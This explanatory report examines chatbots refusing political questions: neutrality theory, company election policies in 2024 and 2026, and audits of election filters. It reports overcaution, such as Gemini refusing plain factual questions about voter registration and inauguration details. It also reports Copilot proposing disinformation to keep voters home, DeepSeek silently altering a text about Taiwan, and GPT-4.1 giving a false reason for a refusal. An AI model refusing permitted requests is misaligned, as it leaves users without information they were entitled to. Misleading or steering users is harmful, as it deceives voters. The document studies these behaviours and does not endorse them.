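# Refusing Political Questions: Whether Chatbots That Decline to Answer Are Seen as Neutral or Biased

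## What does it mean for a chatbot to refuse a political question?

A political refusal is a chatbot's reply to a political question that gives none of the information or argument the user asked for. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write fluent answers to almost any question, including questions about candidates and laws. During the 2024 elections, several companies decided that their chatbots should not answer some of these questions. Google, for instance, gave Gemini an election filter, which detects election questions and replaces the answer with a preset message, while other companies let their chatbots answer. Supporters of refusing argue that it keeps false information away from voters and keeps the chatbot out of partisan disputes. Refusing can also backfire, because a user who asks a plain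 question and gets no answer may suspect a motive.

How much a user loses when a chatbot refuses depends a lot on the question. A factual political question has an answer that anyone can check, such as a registration deadline or the winner of a past election. A contested political question is one that people disagree on because their values differ. The invented replies below show four ways a chatbot could respond to one question of each kind.

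| Kind of reply | "How do I register to vote?" | "Should abortion be legal?" |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | I can't help with questions about elections. | I can't discuss political topics. |
| Redirect | Your state election office has the current rules. | A search engine will show you what people on each side argue. |
| No-stance answer | States offer online, postal or in-person registration, and their deadlines differ. | Supporters of legal abortion stress a woman's right to decide about her own body. Opponents hold that the fetus has a right to life. Many people would allow it in some cases only. |
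| Direct answer | Fill in your state's form, online if the state allows it, and send it in before the deadline. | "Yes, because…" or "No, because…" |

For the registration question, the replies in the last two rows are nearly the same. Correct instructions favour no party, so there is no stance to withhold, and a refusal can only protect the user from a wrong answer. For the abortion question, no official website settles whether abortion should be legal, and any direct answer takes a side. A no-stance answer still gives the user something to think about, and if it sets out each side's main arguments, as the one in the table does, it is a balanced answer.

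Redirects are harder to classify. A chatbot that only redirects users is also refusing, since they still have to find the answer elsewhere. Anthropic uses a milder form for its chatbot, Claude. According to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), users who ask about registration, polling places or election dates see a banner that points them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter service, but Claude can still answer the question.

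Researchers differ in how they define and classify refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, separates refusals that give a reason from those that don't, and has another category for answers that engage with the request but withhold information. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a reply can count as non-compliance without a phrase like "I can't" if the reader can infer that the chatbot is not complying. The political scientist Joan Timoneda counts answers that take no stance as refusals, though most users who received one probably would not. Two studies can therefore correctly report very different refusal rates for the same chatbot.

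### Four definitions

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, give the most exact definitions. They define four ways in which a single reply $M(x)$, from a system $M$ to a user's question $x$, can come closer to neutrality.

A chatbot $M$ **refuses** a question $x$ when its reply is empty of content, written $M(x) = \emptyset$. The reply still contains words, usually an apology.

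A chatbot's reply $M(x)$ to a question $x$ counts as **avoidance** if $\mathrm{dist}(M(x), \{y^{\star}\}) > k$, where $y^{\star}$ is a direct answer, $\mathrm{dist}$ measures how far apart two texts are in meaning, and $k$ is a threshold that someone has to choose. For example, a chatbot asked what share of the budget should go to schools might reply that schools serve students between the ages of 5 and 18. A larger $k$ makes replies safer but more annoying to the user. The formula sets no maximum distance, so even a reply about the weather would count, but Fisher and colleagues add in the text that the reply should be related to the question.

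Under **reasonable pluralism**, the reply contains all $m$ reasonable viewpoints on the question, written $M(x) = \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{m}$. This is close to what a balanced answer attempts. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide which views are "reasonable", a term from the philosopher John Rawls, who left it vague on purpose.

In **output transparency**, written $M(x) = \{y_i, b(i)\}$, the chatbot answers directly, taking a position $y_i$ with bias $i$, and includes a description of that bias, $b(i)$. For example, a reply might open with "As a vegan" and go on to reject eating meat.

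These categories do not exactly match the table's rows. For instance, a response that only refers the user to the election office would probably count as avoidance.

Fisher and colleagues also sketch a decision tree for choosing among the four, which starts from roughly the same split between factual and contested questions. The chatbot should simply answer the registration question, which is about undisputed facts. The abortion question is a request for an opinion, and a chatbot can give a balanced overview of the several well-known views, so the tree leads to reasonable pluralism. "Who is the best president?" has too many possible answers for such an overview, so the tree leads to partial information or avoidance. Some questions fit the tree badly. Whether human activity causes climate change, for example, has a checkable answer but is still politically disputed, and Fisher and colleagues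 admit that their tree handles it poorly. The tree leads to outright refusal only for harmful requests and for conspiracy questions asked in bad faith, so a chatbot following it would not refuse an honest question about voting or abortion.

### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that it can't be achieved, partly for technical reasons. Models learn from people's writing and ratings, which carry those people's biases. A model's word choice is also partly random, so even a model that was neutral on average could favour one viewpoint in a particular reply.

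The remaining arguments are philosophical. A commitment to neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. Moderate views are a political position too, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Taking no position implicitly helps the stronger side by leaving its advantage in place. It would also be impossible to confirm that a reply was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know the intentions behind it.

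The point about moderate views is an objection to chatbots that take a middle position, and it barely applies to those that refuse to answer. The argument that refusing helps the stronger side is a more serious objection to refusals, but it applies only when there is a stronger side and some reason to think an answer would have weakened it. Voter registration is a clear case, because a refusal may keep people who don't know how to register from voting, while those who already know are unaffected. For abortion, it is much less clear who benefits from a refusal, and Fisher and colleagues offer no measurement that would settle it.

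They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and they do not conclude that developers should give up on it. They treat their definitions as approximations, each with drawbacks. They also say that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible, in which the justification for a principle does not depend on any one idea of the good life, provided one accepts that even this kind rests on values like tolerance.

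Refusal does fairly well in their comparison. They rate it well on safety, clarity and fairness, since a refusal contains no slanted content and users can easily see that the chatbot has refused. They rate it lower on usefulness and on users' freedom to get the information they choose. Refusals frustrate people, especially when the question was harmless. Withholding information can also do harm, for example when members of a minority group ask what their rights are. And a chatbot that refuses only one side's questions is biased as a system, even though no single refusal contains slanted content.

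Those marks come from reasoning rather than an experiment. The one for clarity needs some caution, because users may well recognise a refusal but not necessarily know why they got it.

Fisher and colleagues tested ten models that companies had released by early 2025, asking each 44 questions from official US voting websites. Eight never refused. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused two questions and avoided eight, and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash refused three and avoided five. The models almost never refused contested questions, and nine of the ten gave a pluralist reply more than 90 percent of the time. The exception was R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 69 percent. Another model, GPT-4o, labelled the replies. Two human raters agreed with its labels on about 93 percent of a small sample of voting replies, but on only half of a sample about universal rights.

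The labels also don't measure accuracy. One reply that counted as a plain answer warned a US citizen abroad that most states require residency and that absentee rules might exclude them. Other models correctly explained the federal form that citizens abroad use to register and request a ballot.

### Where a refusal comes from

A developer can train a chatbot to refuse political questions. After a model learns to predict text, developers show it examples of good replies. People or other models also rate its replies, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. If the raters reward avoiding political questions, the model learns to avoid them. Anthropic instead uses this kind of training to reward Claude for treating political viewpoints with equal depth, and also tells it to do so in the system prompt.

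A system prompt contains standing instructions that the company places before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. A few words there can change how a model handles politics. The system prompt that Meta suggests to developers for its Llama 4 models, in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, includes the line "do not refuse political prompts." Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) allows the model to give no-stance answers on contested topics, keeping its opinion to itself and giving a fair overview of existing positions instead.

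The third possibility is a separate filter, which checks the question before it reaches the model or the reply before it reaches the user. If the filter's score passes a threshold, the user doesn't get the answer. An older version of Google's developer documentation listed a "Civic integrity" filter next to those for harassment and hate speech, and said it covered "Election-related queries." Because that description names a subject rather than a harm, it fits a question about how to register to vote as well as one about which candidate is corrupt. The newer version, Google's *Safety settings*, no longer lists the category.

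These three sources of refusal can look identical to a user, because each may produce the same polite sentence. Asking the chatbot why it refused does not help much. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, and ran the test again every two weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China and gave the page's length as a reason, yet it repeated longer pages in more than 380 instances. Sometimes there was no visible refusal. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek's chatbot replaced it with a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China."

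Refusal behaviour also changes without notice. In early September 2025, the share of abortion pages that GPT-5 refused rose from zero to 20 percent, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication. GPT-4.1 began refusing more of them soon afterwards. OpenAI had not announced any change. Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the main abortion page another 100 times, got 88 open refusals and 12 disguised ones, and concluded that refusals had probably increased. They could not tell whether a policy decision had caused the increase.

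Outsiders can sometimes learn more about the source of a refusal. OpenAI offers its moderation filter as a separate service, so Dai and colleagues could test it apart from the models. The filter flagged 2.4 percent of the pages, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent. Developers who use Google's models get an error code when a filter intervenes. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its consumer apps, but the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026) that it does not do so for all of its products. Someone using an ordinary chat window has none of this information, and neither does a researcher who has only the replies.

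### What refusing is supposed to achieve

People make three different claims for refusing political questions: that it prevents harm, that it treats the political sides equally, and that users see it as neutral. These claims are easy to confuse. In *"Enhanced Civic Answers" in Safety Settings?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user pcfrankplads asked what the setting was for, and the reply named both harmful content and bias, as though one setting would address both.

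The claim about harm is mostly about factual questions. Testing it requires knowing how often the chatbot would have given a wrong answer and what users do after a refusal. Not hearing a wrong deadline helps a voter who then checks the election office's website, but not one who gives up or asks a worse source.

Testing whether a chatbot treats political sides equally requires an audit, a study that sends the chatbot a planned set of questions and scores the replies. The auditor writes questions that match except for the political side, and looks for a refusal gap, a difference in how often the chatbot refuses each set. Fisher and colleagues express the ideal as $M(x|K) \approx M(x|L)$, meaning that the same question $x$ should get about the same reply whether the background information is $K$ or $L$, for example a user in a liberal state or in a conservative one. *Are LLMs Stifling Political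 Speech* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports that models refused 14 percent of requests for flyers and poems criticising governments in permissive countries, and 34 percent when the target was a government in a restrictive country. Because this gap is between countries, it doesn't show whether models treat Democrats and Republicans equally.

Researchers have to ask people whether refusals seem neutral, because an audit cannot show how users see them. These studies measure perceived slant, the side that readers think a reply favours, whatever its author intended. A chatbot could refuse questions about two candidates at the same rate and still look partisan to a voter who had asked about only one of them. Andrew Hall and two coauthors measured perceived slant in ordinary answers and found, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, that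 users overwhelmingly saw several popular models as leaning left. Companies have reason to care about such judgments. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT only works as a tool for learning if people trust it to be objective. OpenAI also counts unnecessary refusals among its five types of political bias, as Windows Central reported in *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*.

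## Which companies refused election questions in 2024, and what do they do now?

During the 2024 campaigns, Google and Microsoft made their chatbots refuse many election questions, including factual ones. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly let theirs answer and added links to official voting information. Google had changed its policy by the November 2026 US midterms, and Gemini now gives polling places, registration deadlines and results. The best-known chatbots still decline to recommend whom to vote for.

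### Google

Google announced the first restrictions in a December 2023 blog post, *How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections*. From early 2024, it would limit the types of election questions that Bard and Search Generative Experience answered. Bard was its chatbot, renamed Gemini in February 2024, and Search Generative Experience placed AI-written summaries above ordinary search results. Google gave its reason as "an abundance of caution on such an important topic", but did not say which questions it meant or which mistakes it feared.

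In the same post, Google promised to show official information at the top of ordinary search results. Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects voting rules from election offices, would help supply details about how and where to vote. The Associated Press, a news agency that counts votes on election night, would supply the results. So Google had reliable election data from the start and withheld only the text its models generated.

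A similar notice for the European Parliament elections followed in February 2024, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. On 12 March, Google's India team announced that the limits had begun to take effect. Field reported in *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot* that they already applied in the United States and India. Google confirmed to TechCrunch that it was extending them to every country with an upcoming election.

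Anyone who asked Gemini about a party, a candidate or a politician now got a preset message: "I'm still learning how to answer this question. In the meantime, try Google Search." The wording is a little misleading. Gemini could answer, and did when TechCrunch misspelled the question, but Google had decided that users shouldn't see an answer.

The limits applied to factual questions as well as contested ones. Tech Monitor got the preset message when it asked whether Biden should win a second term and when it asked how to register to vote in the UK. The question "who is Donald Trump" also produced it. Google's developer documentation defined the old "Civic integrity" filter just as broadly.

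Google published its plan to restrict answers to election questions in December 2023, before two controversies in February gave it more reason for caution. A user asked Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, and Gemini replied that Modi had been accused of policies that some characterised as fascist. India's deputy IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, called the reply a direct violation of the country's IT rules. Soon afterwards the government told technology firms to get its permission before launching new AI models, though it later limited this to "significant" companies. Also in February, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people because some were historically inaccurate. A spokesperson told CNBC that the March rollout of the election restrictions simply followed the December plan.

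The limits also applied to breaking news. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* reports that Gemini refused to discuss the July 2024 attempt and told Fox News Digital that it could not help with "elections and political figures right now".

In late August, Google extended the restrictions to AI Overviews, which had replaced Search Generative Experience, and to AI summaries of YouTube live chats, image generation in Gemini, and Gems, which are versions of Gemini that users customise. It gave a fuller reason this time, saying that users depended on it for current information about candidates, voting and results, and that the new technology "can make mistakes as it learns or as news breaks." This is a sensible reason not to list candidates, since some may drop out in the months after a model finishes training. It is a weaker reason to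 refuse questions about how registration works, which changes less often, and it has little to do with contested questions.

Google kept its limits on Gemini after the election. On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the conservative Media Research Center asked Gemini for the day, time and place of the ceremony. Gemini refused, while ChatGPT and Grok answered, according to NewsBusters' *Google AI Undermines Trump's Inauguration in Latest Act of Defiance* (2025). Six weeks later, TechCrunch's *Google still limits how Gemini answers political questions* (2025) found the restrictions still in place. Claude, Meta AI and ChatGPT answered the questions that Gemini declined, according to the account of the tests in All Global News' *Gemini's Political Question Limits* (2025). When Gemini did answer a political question, it had trouble naming the current president and vice president,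 which gave some support to Google's caution. Google blamed confusion over Trump's nonconsecutive terms.

Google lifted the restrictions within the following fifteen months. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Gemini and AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google Search, now responded to election questions. The default search page still left out AI-written text for election searches.

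On 9 September 2026, Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, announced that the company was adding polling locations, registration deadlines and live results to Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews (Richardson, 2026, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). The data come from state and local governments, Democracy Works and the Associated Press. Google had named the last two as suppliers for ordinary search in December 2023, nearly three years before it connected them to its AI products. A supplied deadline is much less likely to be out of date than one a model recalls from training, so the change directly addresses the risk Google described in August 2024.

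Richardson's post contains no rule for contested questions. But Google says in a general description of Gemini's behaviour that the chatbot should present several points of view on divisive topics in a balanced way, unless the user asks for a particular one.

Google still treats election questions differently from other questions. In October 2026, its AI Mode sent American users to the Federal Election Commission when they asked who had won the 2020 election (Bickerton, 2026, *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*). Google called this a "technical gap". In a statement quoted in *AI Chatbots Won't Tell You How to Vote* (Novak, 2026), the company said its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older elections against historical records.

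### Microsoft

Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, began refusing election questions after outsiders showed that it answered some of them falsely. In late 2023, WIRED's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Replies to Election Questions With Conspiracies* presented research in which Copilot often responded to election questions with falsehoods and conspiracy theories. When WIRED's reporters then asked Copilot for polling locations in the 2024 US election, it linked to an article about Vladimir Putin running for re-election in Russia. By March 2024, a Microsoft representative had told The Verge that the company had released updates in response to findings like these.

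At about the same time, on 14 March 2024, the European Commission asked Microsoft about the risks of the AI features in its search engine, Bing, including Copilot. Microsoft's reply left out some internal documents and data, and on 17 May, less than a month before the European Parliament elections, the Commission followed up with a legally binding request. It suspected that Bing might have breached the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, through invented answers, viral deepfakes and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. Microsoft had ten days to respond. The European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) says that failing to respond could lead to a fine of up to 1 percent of annual turnover and further payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover.

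By June 2024, Copilot and Gemini were refusing to say who had won the 2020 US presidential election. The Decoder reported that Microsoft planned to send some election questions to search while it improved its AI for the 2024 elections. Microsoft's safeguards covered questions about parties and candidates, but AlgorithmWatch, a German research organisation, found that they worked less well on questions about candidates.

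It is unclear whether the Commission forced Copilot to stop answering. The order of events fits that explanation, but the Commission had asked for documents, and Microsoft could also have reduced the risk by making Copilot's answers more accurate. The bad publicity alone may have prompted the change.

Microsoft's current rule is harder to establish, because in June 2026 Bernard found no updated statement from the company for the midterms. Its last election commitments dated from before the 2024 vote and mostly concerned deepfakes, although they also mentioned partnerships to bring reliable election sources into Bing.

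### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI announced in early 2024 that ChatGPT would refer users to CanIVote.org, a website that state election officials run. It also tightened its rules to bar users from using ChatGPT to campaign, lobby, impersonate a candidate or discourage people from voting. These rules limit what people may do with ChatGPT's output, but they still allow voters to ask about candidates.

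It is less certain how much ChatGPT told people before sending them to the official site. In an article on Google's August restrictions, The Decoder wrote that ChatGPT, Microsoft's chatbot and Grok also refused to give AI-generated answers to election questions and pointed to official sources instead. That could easily describe ChatGPT's redirects on where to vote, but not its handling of political questions in general, at least by March 2025, when TechCrunch found it answering them.

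By the 20 October update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT was showing American users Democracy Works data on registration, deadlines and voting locations for the midterms in the chat, in whatever language they used. Its replies also link to official sources so that people can check the details. After polls close, ChatGPT gives live vote counts from the Associated Press for the United States and Brazil.

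For contested questions, OpenAI relies on its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Under a principle called "Seeking the Truth Together," ChatGPT should be objective by default while leaving the user in control, and it should not conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to steer the user. A refusal meant to steer the user could violate that principle. A refusal out of caution would not obviously violate it, but OpenAI's separate measure of political bias would still count it as a fault if it was unnecessary.

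OpenAI still bans some political uses. It accepts no political advertising, and users may not use ChatGPT to produce campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use it for planning, translation and internal briefings. Bernard noticed that OpenAI's formal policy is stricter and prohibits any use for political campaigning.

Anthropic has kept the same basic approach since 2024, when it first added election banners to Claude. Its midterms banner uses TurboVote, which Democracy Works also runs, and in April 2026 it promised a similar banner for Brazil's elections later that year. Anthropic argues that AI models can be a positive force for democracy if they answer political questions accurately and impartially. This is almost the reverse of Google's reason for refusing in 2024.

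Anthropic also tests whether Claude refuses too much. One test uses 300 harmful election requests, such as writing misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as creating campaign content. Claude fails a prompt if it refuses a legitimate request or fulfills a harmful one. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent.

A second test deals with outdated knowledge, the problem that worried Google. Anthropic wrote more than 200 questions about the midterms, put each in three different wordings, and checked whether Claude searched the web before answering. Opus 4.7 searched 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95 percent. These figures don't measure how often the final answer was right, and Anthropic still advises people to verify anything important.

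Claude has meanwhile become more reluctant to give opinions. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots two quizzes that place people on a political scale, and repeated the request up to five times if a chatbot declined. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly chose an answer. Its successor, Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, refused far more often. When it did choose, it sometimes added that its choice was arbitrary and made only because the researchers insisted. Gemini refused consistently, saying that an AI has no political beliefs. These refusals differ a lot from the ones in 2024, because they withhold the chatbot's opinion rather than information about the election.

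### Meta, xAI and Perplexity

Meta has published little about how its chatbot, Meta AI, should handle elections. The chatbot answered the political questions in TechCrunch's March 2025 tests. Meta's statement for the 2026 elections covers labels for AI-generated material, deceptive influence campaigns and account security, but, as Bernard points out, it includes no safeguards for Meta AI or the Llama models. Meta's clearest instruction is still the line in its suggested Llama 4 system prompt against refusing political prompts.

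Elon Musk's company xAI offers the chatbot Grok on the social network X. In August 2024, five secretaries of state, the officials who run elections in many US states, wrote to Musk that Grok had given users false information about ballot deadlines. They asked him to have it send voters to CanIVote.org, as ChatGPT did. Later in 2024, X had Grok direct users to Vote.gov, a federal website, instead, according to ZeroHedge's *Google Restricts Election-Related Content From Its AI Products*.

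In June 2026, Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI and cited the San Francisco Standard for the claim that Grok would readily endorse candidates. By November, Grok seemed less willing to do so. The day before the midterms, Novak described asking ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok how to vote. All four declined to say, but offered to compare the candidates and propositions on the California ballot. Novak calls these tests cursory, so they don't prove that xAI had changed a rule. Grok may respond differently to different wordings.

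Chatbots can also take sides without making a recommendation. Novak asked Grok whether immigration is good for the United States. It first replied that this was not a yes-or-no question, then called skilled, legal immigration a "clear net positive" and listed the costs of low-skilled and illegal immigration. ChatGPT responded mostly with more questions, such as how many people the country should admit each year.

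Perplexity, an AI search engine, never chose to refuse election questions. In March 2024, its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told The Verge that its algorithms favoured reliable sources such as news outlets and that it always gave links so that users could check its answers. In November 2024, it opened an elections page with data from the Associated Press and Democracy Works, but the page was inactive by June 2026. Google and OpenAI connected their own chatbots to the same two suppliers in 2026. Perplexity prohibits using its service for political campaigns.

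Whom to vote for was the only question that all four chatbots in Novak's test refused to answer, and fairly few people ask it. In a poll that Novak cites, 8 percent of American adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Of those users, 40 percent, or about 3 percent of all adults, had asked whom to vote for, while 78 percent had asked where candidates stood on particular issues. In 2024, Gemini would have refused both questions.

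### Was Gemini still blocking election questions in Brazil?

Reports from Brazil seem to contradict the change at Google. On 10 September 2026, one day after Richardson's announcement, the Porto Alegre newspaper Jornal Já reported a "preventive block" on Gemini's answers about elections, candidates and the electoral calendar. According to the article, *Eleições 2026* (2026), the block was global and covered even basic questions, such as who a candidate is and what they propose.

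The article's details suggest that it describes an older policy. It says that Google began the block in late 2023, expanded it in 2024, and designed it for the unusually large number of elections that year, including Brazil's municipal ones. It attributes this to Google without naming a spokesperson or document. The limits were indeed "global" in 2024, but the article probably presented them as new.

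Brazilian users also seem to have received answers about politicians from Gemini in 2026. In February, Gemini and Claude were assessing the presidential candidates one by one, with pros and cons, but not choosing between them, according to the blog mundo1phone (2026). *TSE cobra explicações do Google após IA atribuir falas falsas a Lula* (Fraga, 2026) reported that in October the country's electoral court asked Google to explain why Gemini and AI Mode had attributed false statements to President Lula. Gemini could hardly have done so if it blocked every question about politicians. Some limits may have remained in Brazil, since nobody seems to have put Jornal Já's example questions to Gemini there that September, and Richardson's announcement was only about the United States.

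In March 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) banned chatbots from recommending or ranking candidates and parties, or giving opinions about them, even when a user asks. Its head, Justice Cármen Lúcia, had warned in January that chatbots could "contaminate" the October vote. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) describes a rule against taking stances, so a chatbot can still explain how to vote or what each candidate has proposed. The TSE therefore did not require the block that Jornal Já described, which the newspaper itself calls Google's internal policy.

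The companies were slow to comply. In April, chatbots were still telling people who the best candidate was. The Institute for Technology and Society in Rio (ITS Rio) asked several AI systems "who should I vote for?" in March, before the rule took effect, and again in May for the second round of its *Boca de IA* (2026). In July, TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026) set out the compliance plans that internet companies, including chatbot providers, had to file. A study by the campaign group Eko found chatbots still suggesting candidates in August, according to *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos* (Lopes, 2026).

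By early October, researchers at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university, had found that AI systems avoided recommending a vote. They also found that Lula was named first in 98.7 percent of the answers that mentioned both him and Flávio Bolsonaro, according to *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026). Caparroz cautions that this order isn't a sign of political preference.

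### What pushed the companies

The TSE's rule specifies what a chatbot must not do. Most other pressure on companies has been less precise, and it has pushed them both to refuse political questions and to answer them.

The European Union presses companies mainly over harm. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission's election guidelines name generative AI as one such risk. The Commission questioned Microsoft on these grounds and asked X how it was dealing with the effect of generative AI on elections. The law doesn't require companies to refuse election questions, but a company that fears a fine for misleading voters can remove much of the risk by switching the answers off, which is quicker than making them accurate.

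Fear of lawsuits may have a similar effect. Jason Thatcher, a business professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Novak that companies keep their chatbots from recommending candidates because they "don't want litigation". If someone blames a chatbot for an election result, the company can reply that the chatbot never told anyone how to vote. Thatcher is an outsider guessing at the companies' motives, and his guess explains why chatbots don't recommend candidates better than it explains why Google's refused to describe voter registration.

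In the United States, the loudest complaints have been about political bias and censorship. Gemini's refusals to answer questions about the assassination attempt and the inauguration gave conservative critics two easy examples. NewsBusters treated the second refusal as defiance of Trump, though the preset message would have been much the same for a Democrat.

In July 2025, the White House issued an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Researchers at Brookings object that its definition of ideological bias is very broad and includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order does not regulate what chatbots tell the public, but companies that want federal contracts have a reason to pay attention to it. Its two standards could conflict on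 refusals, because a model that declines every political question, including requests for a registration deadline, might pass as neutral but would be hard to call truth-seeking.

Brookings found little sign that companies had changed their chatbots' politics in response to pressure from Washington. The researchers compared the quiz results with those from a similar analysis in 2024. Among the mainstream chatbots, only Grok had clearly moved to the right, and only on one of the two quizzes. The comparison measured slant in the chatbots' answers and wasn't designed to detect whether companies had responded to the pressure by refusing fewer questions.

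Bernard suspects something like this has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals to discuss politics against a model when they measure bias, and Bernard finds it hard to see why a refusal would be a sign of bias, unless one shares the right's view that it is censorship. Fisher and colleagues' point about one-sided refusals gives a less partisan reason to count a difference in refusals between the two sides. But it doesn't justify marking down a chatbot that refuses both sides equally, so Bernard has a point about the metrics.

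Members of Congress have pressed for accuracy and honesty. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, wrote to technology companies in March 2026 to recommend measures against deceptive election content. A group of House members wrote to AI companies on 13 May to ask which data they train their models on. The members argue in *Joint Letter to AI Companies on Election* (Rep. Lawler's office, 2026) that companies whose tools are replacing search engines have responsibilities closer to those of a broadcaster or publisher than those of a software firm. A company could respond to that argument by refusing election questions altogether, but the members also stress that voters need accessible information.

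Supplying official data helps with several of these demands. It makes chatbots less likely to give a wrong deadline, which matters in Brussels, and it gives critics in Washington fewer refusals to complain about. That may be why Google and OpenAI use the same two suppliers. But politics may have had less to do with the change than the timing suggests. The 2026 election statements from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention the White House order, and the data had become easier to use as chatbots got better at searching the web.

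| Company | Rule in 2024 | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini and AI search features) | Refuse questions about elections, candidates and parties, and point users to Google Search | Answer, using official voting data and Associated Press results in the US; give several views on divisive topics |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Refuse some election questions and send users to search | No updated election statement as of June |
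| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Refer voters to CanIVote.org; ban campaign use | Answer, using Democracy Works and Associated Press data; stay objective by default; ban political ads and mass campaign messages |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Answer, with a banner linking to voting information | Answer, with a TurboVote banner in the US and web search |
| Meta (Meta AI) | No clear rule; answered political questions by March 2025 | No published election safeguards for the chatbot as of June |
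| xAI (Grok) | Direct users to Vote.gov, after the officials' complaint in August | No clear election policy as of June; declined to recommend a vote in a November test |
| Perplexity | Answer with links to sources; elections page from November | Elections page inactive as of June; ban on use for political campaigns |

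## Did the election filters block what they were meant to block?

In 2024, Google's election filter blocked nearly every election question that researchers asked Gemini. Microsoft's blocked about half of those they asked Copilot, and the share varied greatly with the language of the question. Neither company published what its filter was meant to block, so the researchers had to set their own standard. They generally expected a filter to block any question about an election, a party or a candidate.

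An election filter can make two kinds of mistake. It can let the chatbot answer an election question it was meant to block (under-blocking), or it can stop a harmless question, such as a request for the address of an election office (over-blocking). Both depend on the filter's threshold, so a company can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

In Europe, Google and Microsoft were also trying to stop their chatbots from helping dishonest campaigners. In spring 2024, AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates online platforms, and the Dutch current affairs programme Nieuwsuur asked Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for campaign strategies for the European Parliament election. *Chatbots*, by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues, reports that Copilot suggested keeping Dutch voters at home by spreading "deliberately incorrect information" through anonymous channels, with slogans such as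 "the EU wants to ban our cheese".

After Nieuwsuur told the companies about its test, Gemini refused all ten requests, and Copilot soon got a similar filter. *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) dates Copilot's filter to 9 May 2024. The European Commission sent Microsoft its legally binding request eight days later, so that request can't have prompted the filter, but the Commission's milder questions in March may have.

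### How researchers test a filter

Researchers audit a filter by asking questions in different languages, about different elections and through different interfaces, then scoring each reply as blocked or answered. They ask each question more than once because replies can change. For the 2026 US midterms, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, for a total of 400 prompts per model.

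*Algorithmic Auditing of LLM-based search engines* (2024) describes software that AI Forensics built to submit thousands of prompts to Copilot, because typing them by hand is impractical. Researchers write question templates with blanks for a party, country or topic, and the software fills in the blanks and translates the results. It then opens Copilot in a browser, connects through an internet address in the chosen country, submits each prompt and saves the reply. In its first use, 119 templates and 512 names and topics produced 11,164 prompts.

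Copilot's blocked replies appeared in a different part of the web page's code from its ordinary answers and always had the same text: "Looks like I can't respond to this topic. Explore Bing Search results." This let Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) tell the filter's message from a refusal that the model had written itself. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, they call the filter "active" moderation and changes to the model's training "passive" moderation, and they measured only the active kind.

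What an audit counts as a refusal affects its results. Romano and colleagues did not count a reply as blocked when ChatGPT said that it had no information about an election result. AlgorithmWatch's study of German state elections used a broader category. In Marsh (2024), *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*, the example of a refusal is "I don't have information about this person." The same reply could therefore count as a refusal in one audit and not in the other.

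### Copilot in ten languages

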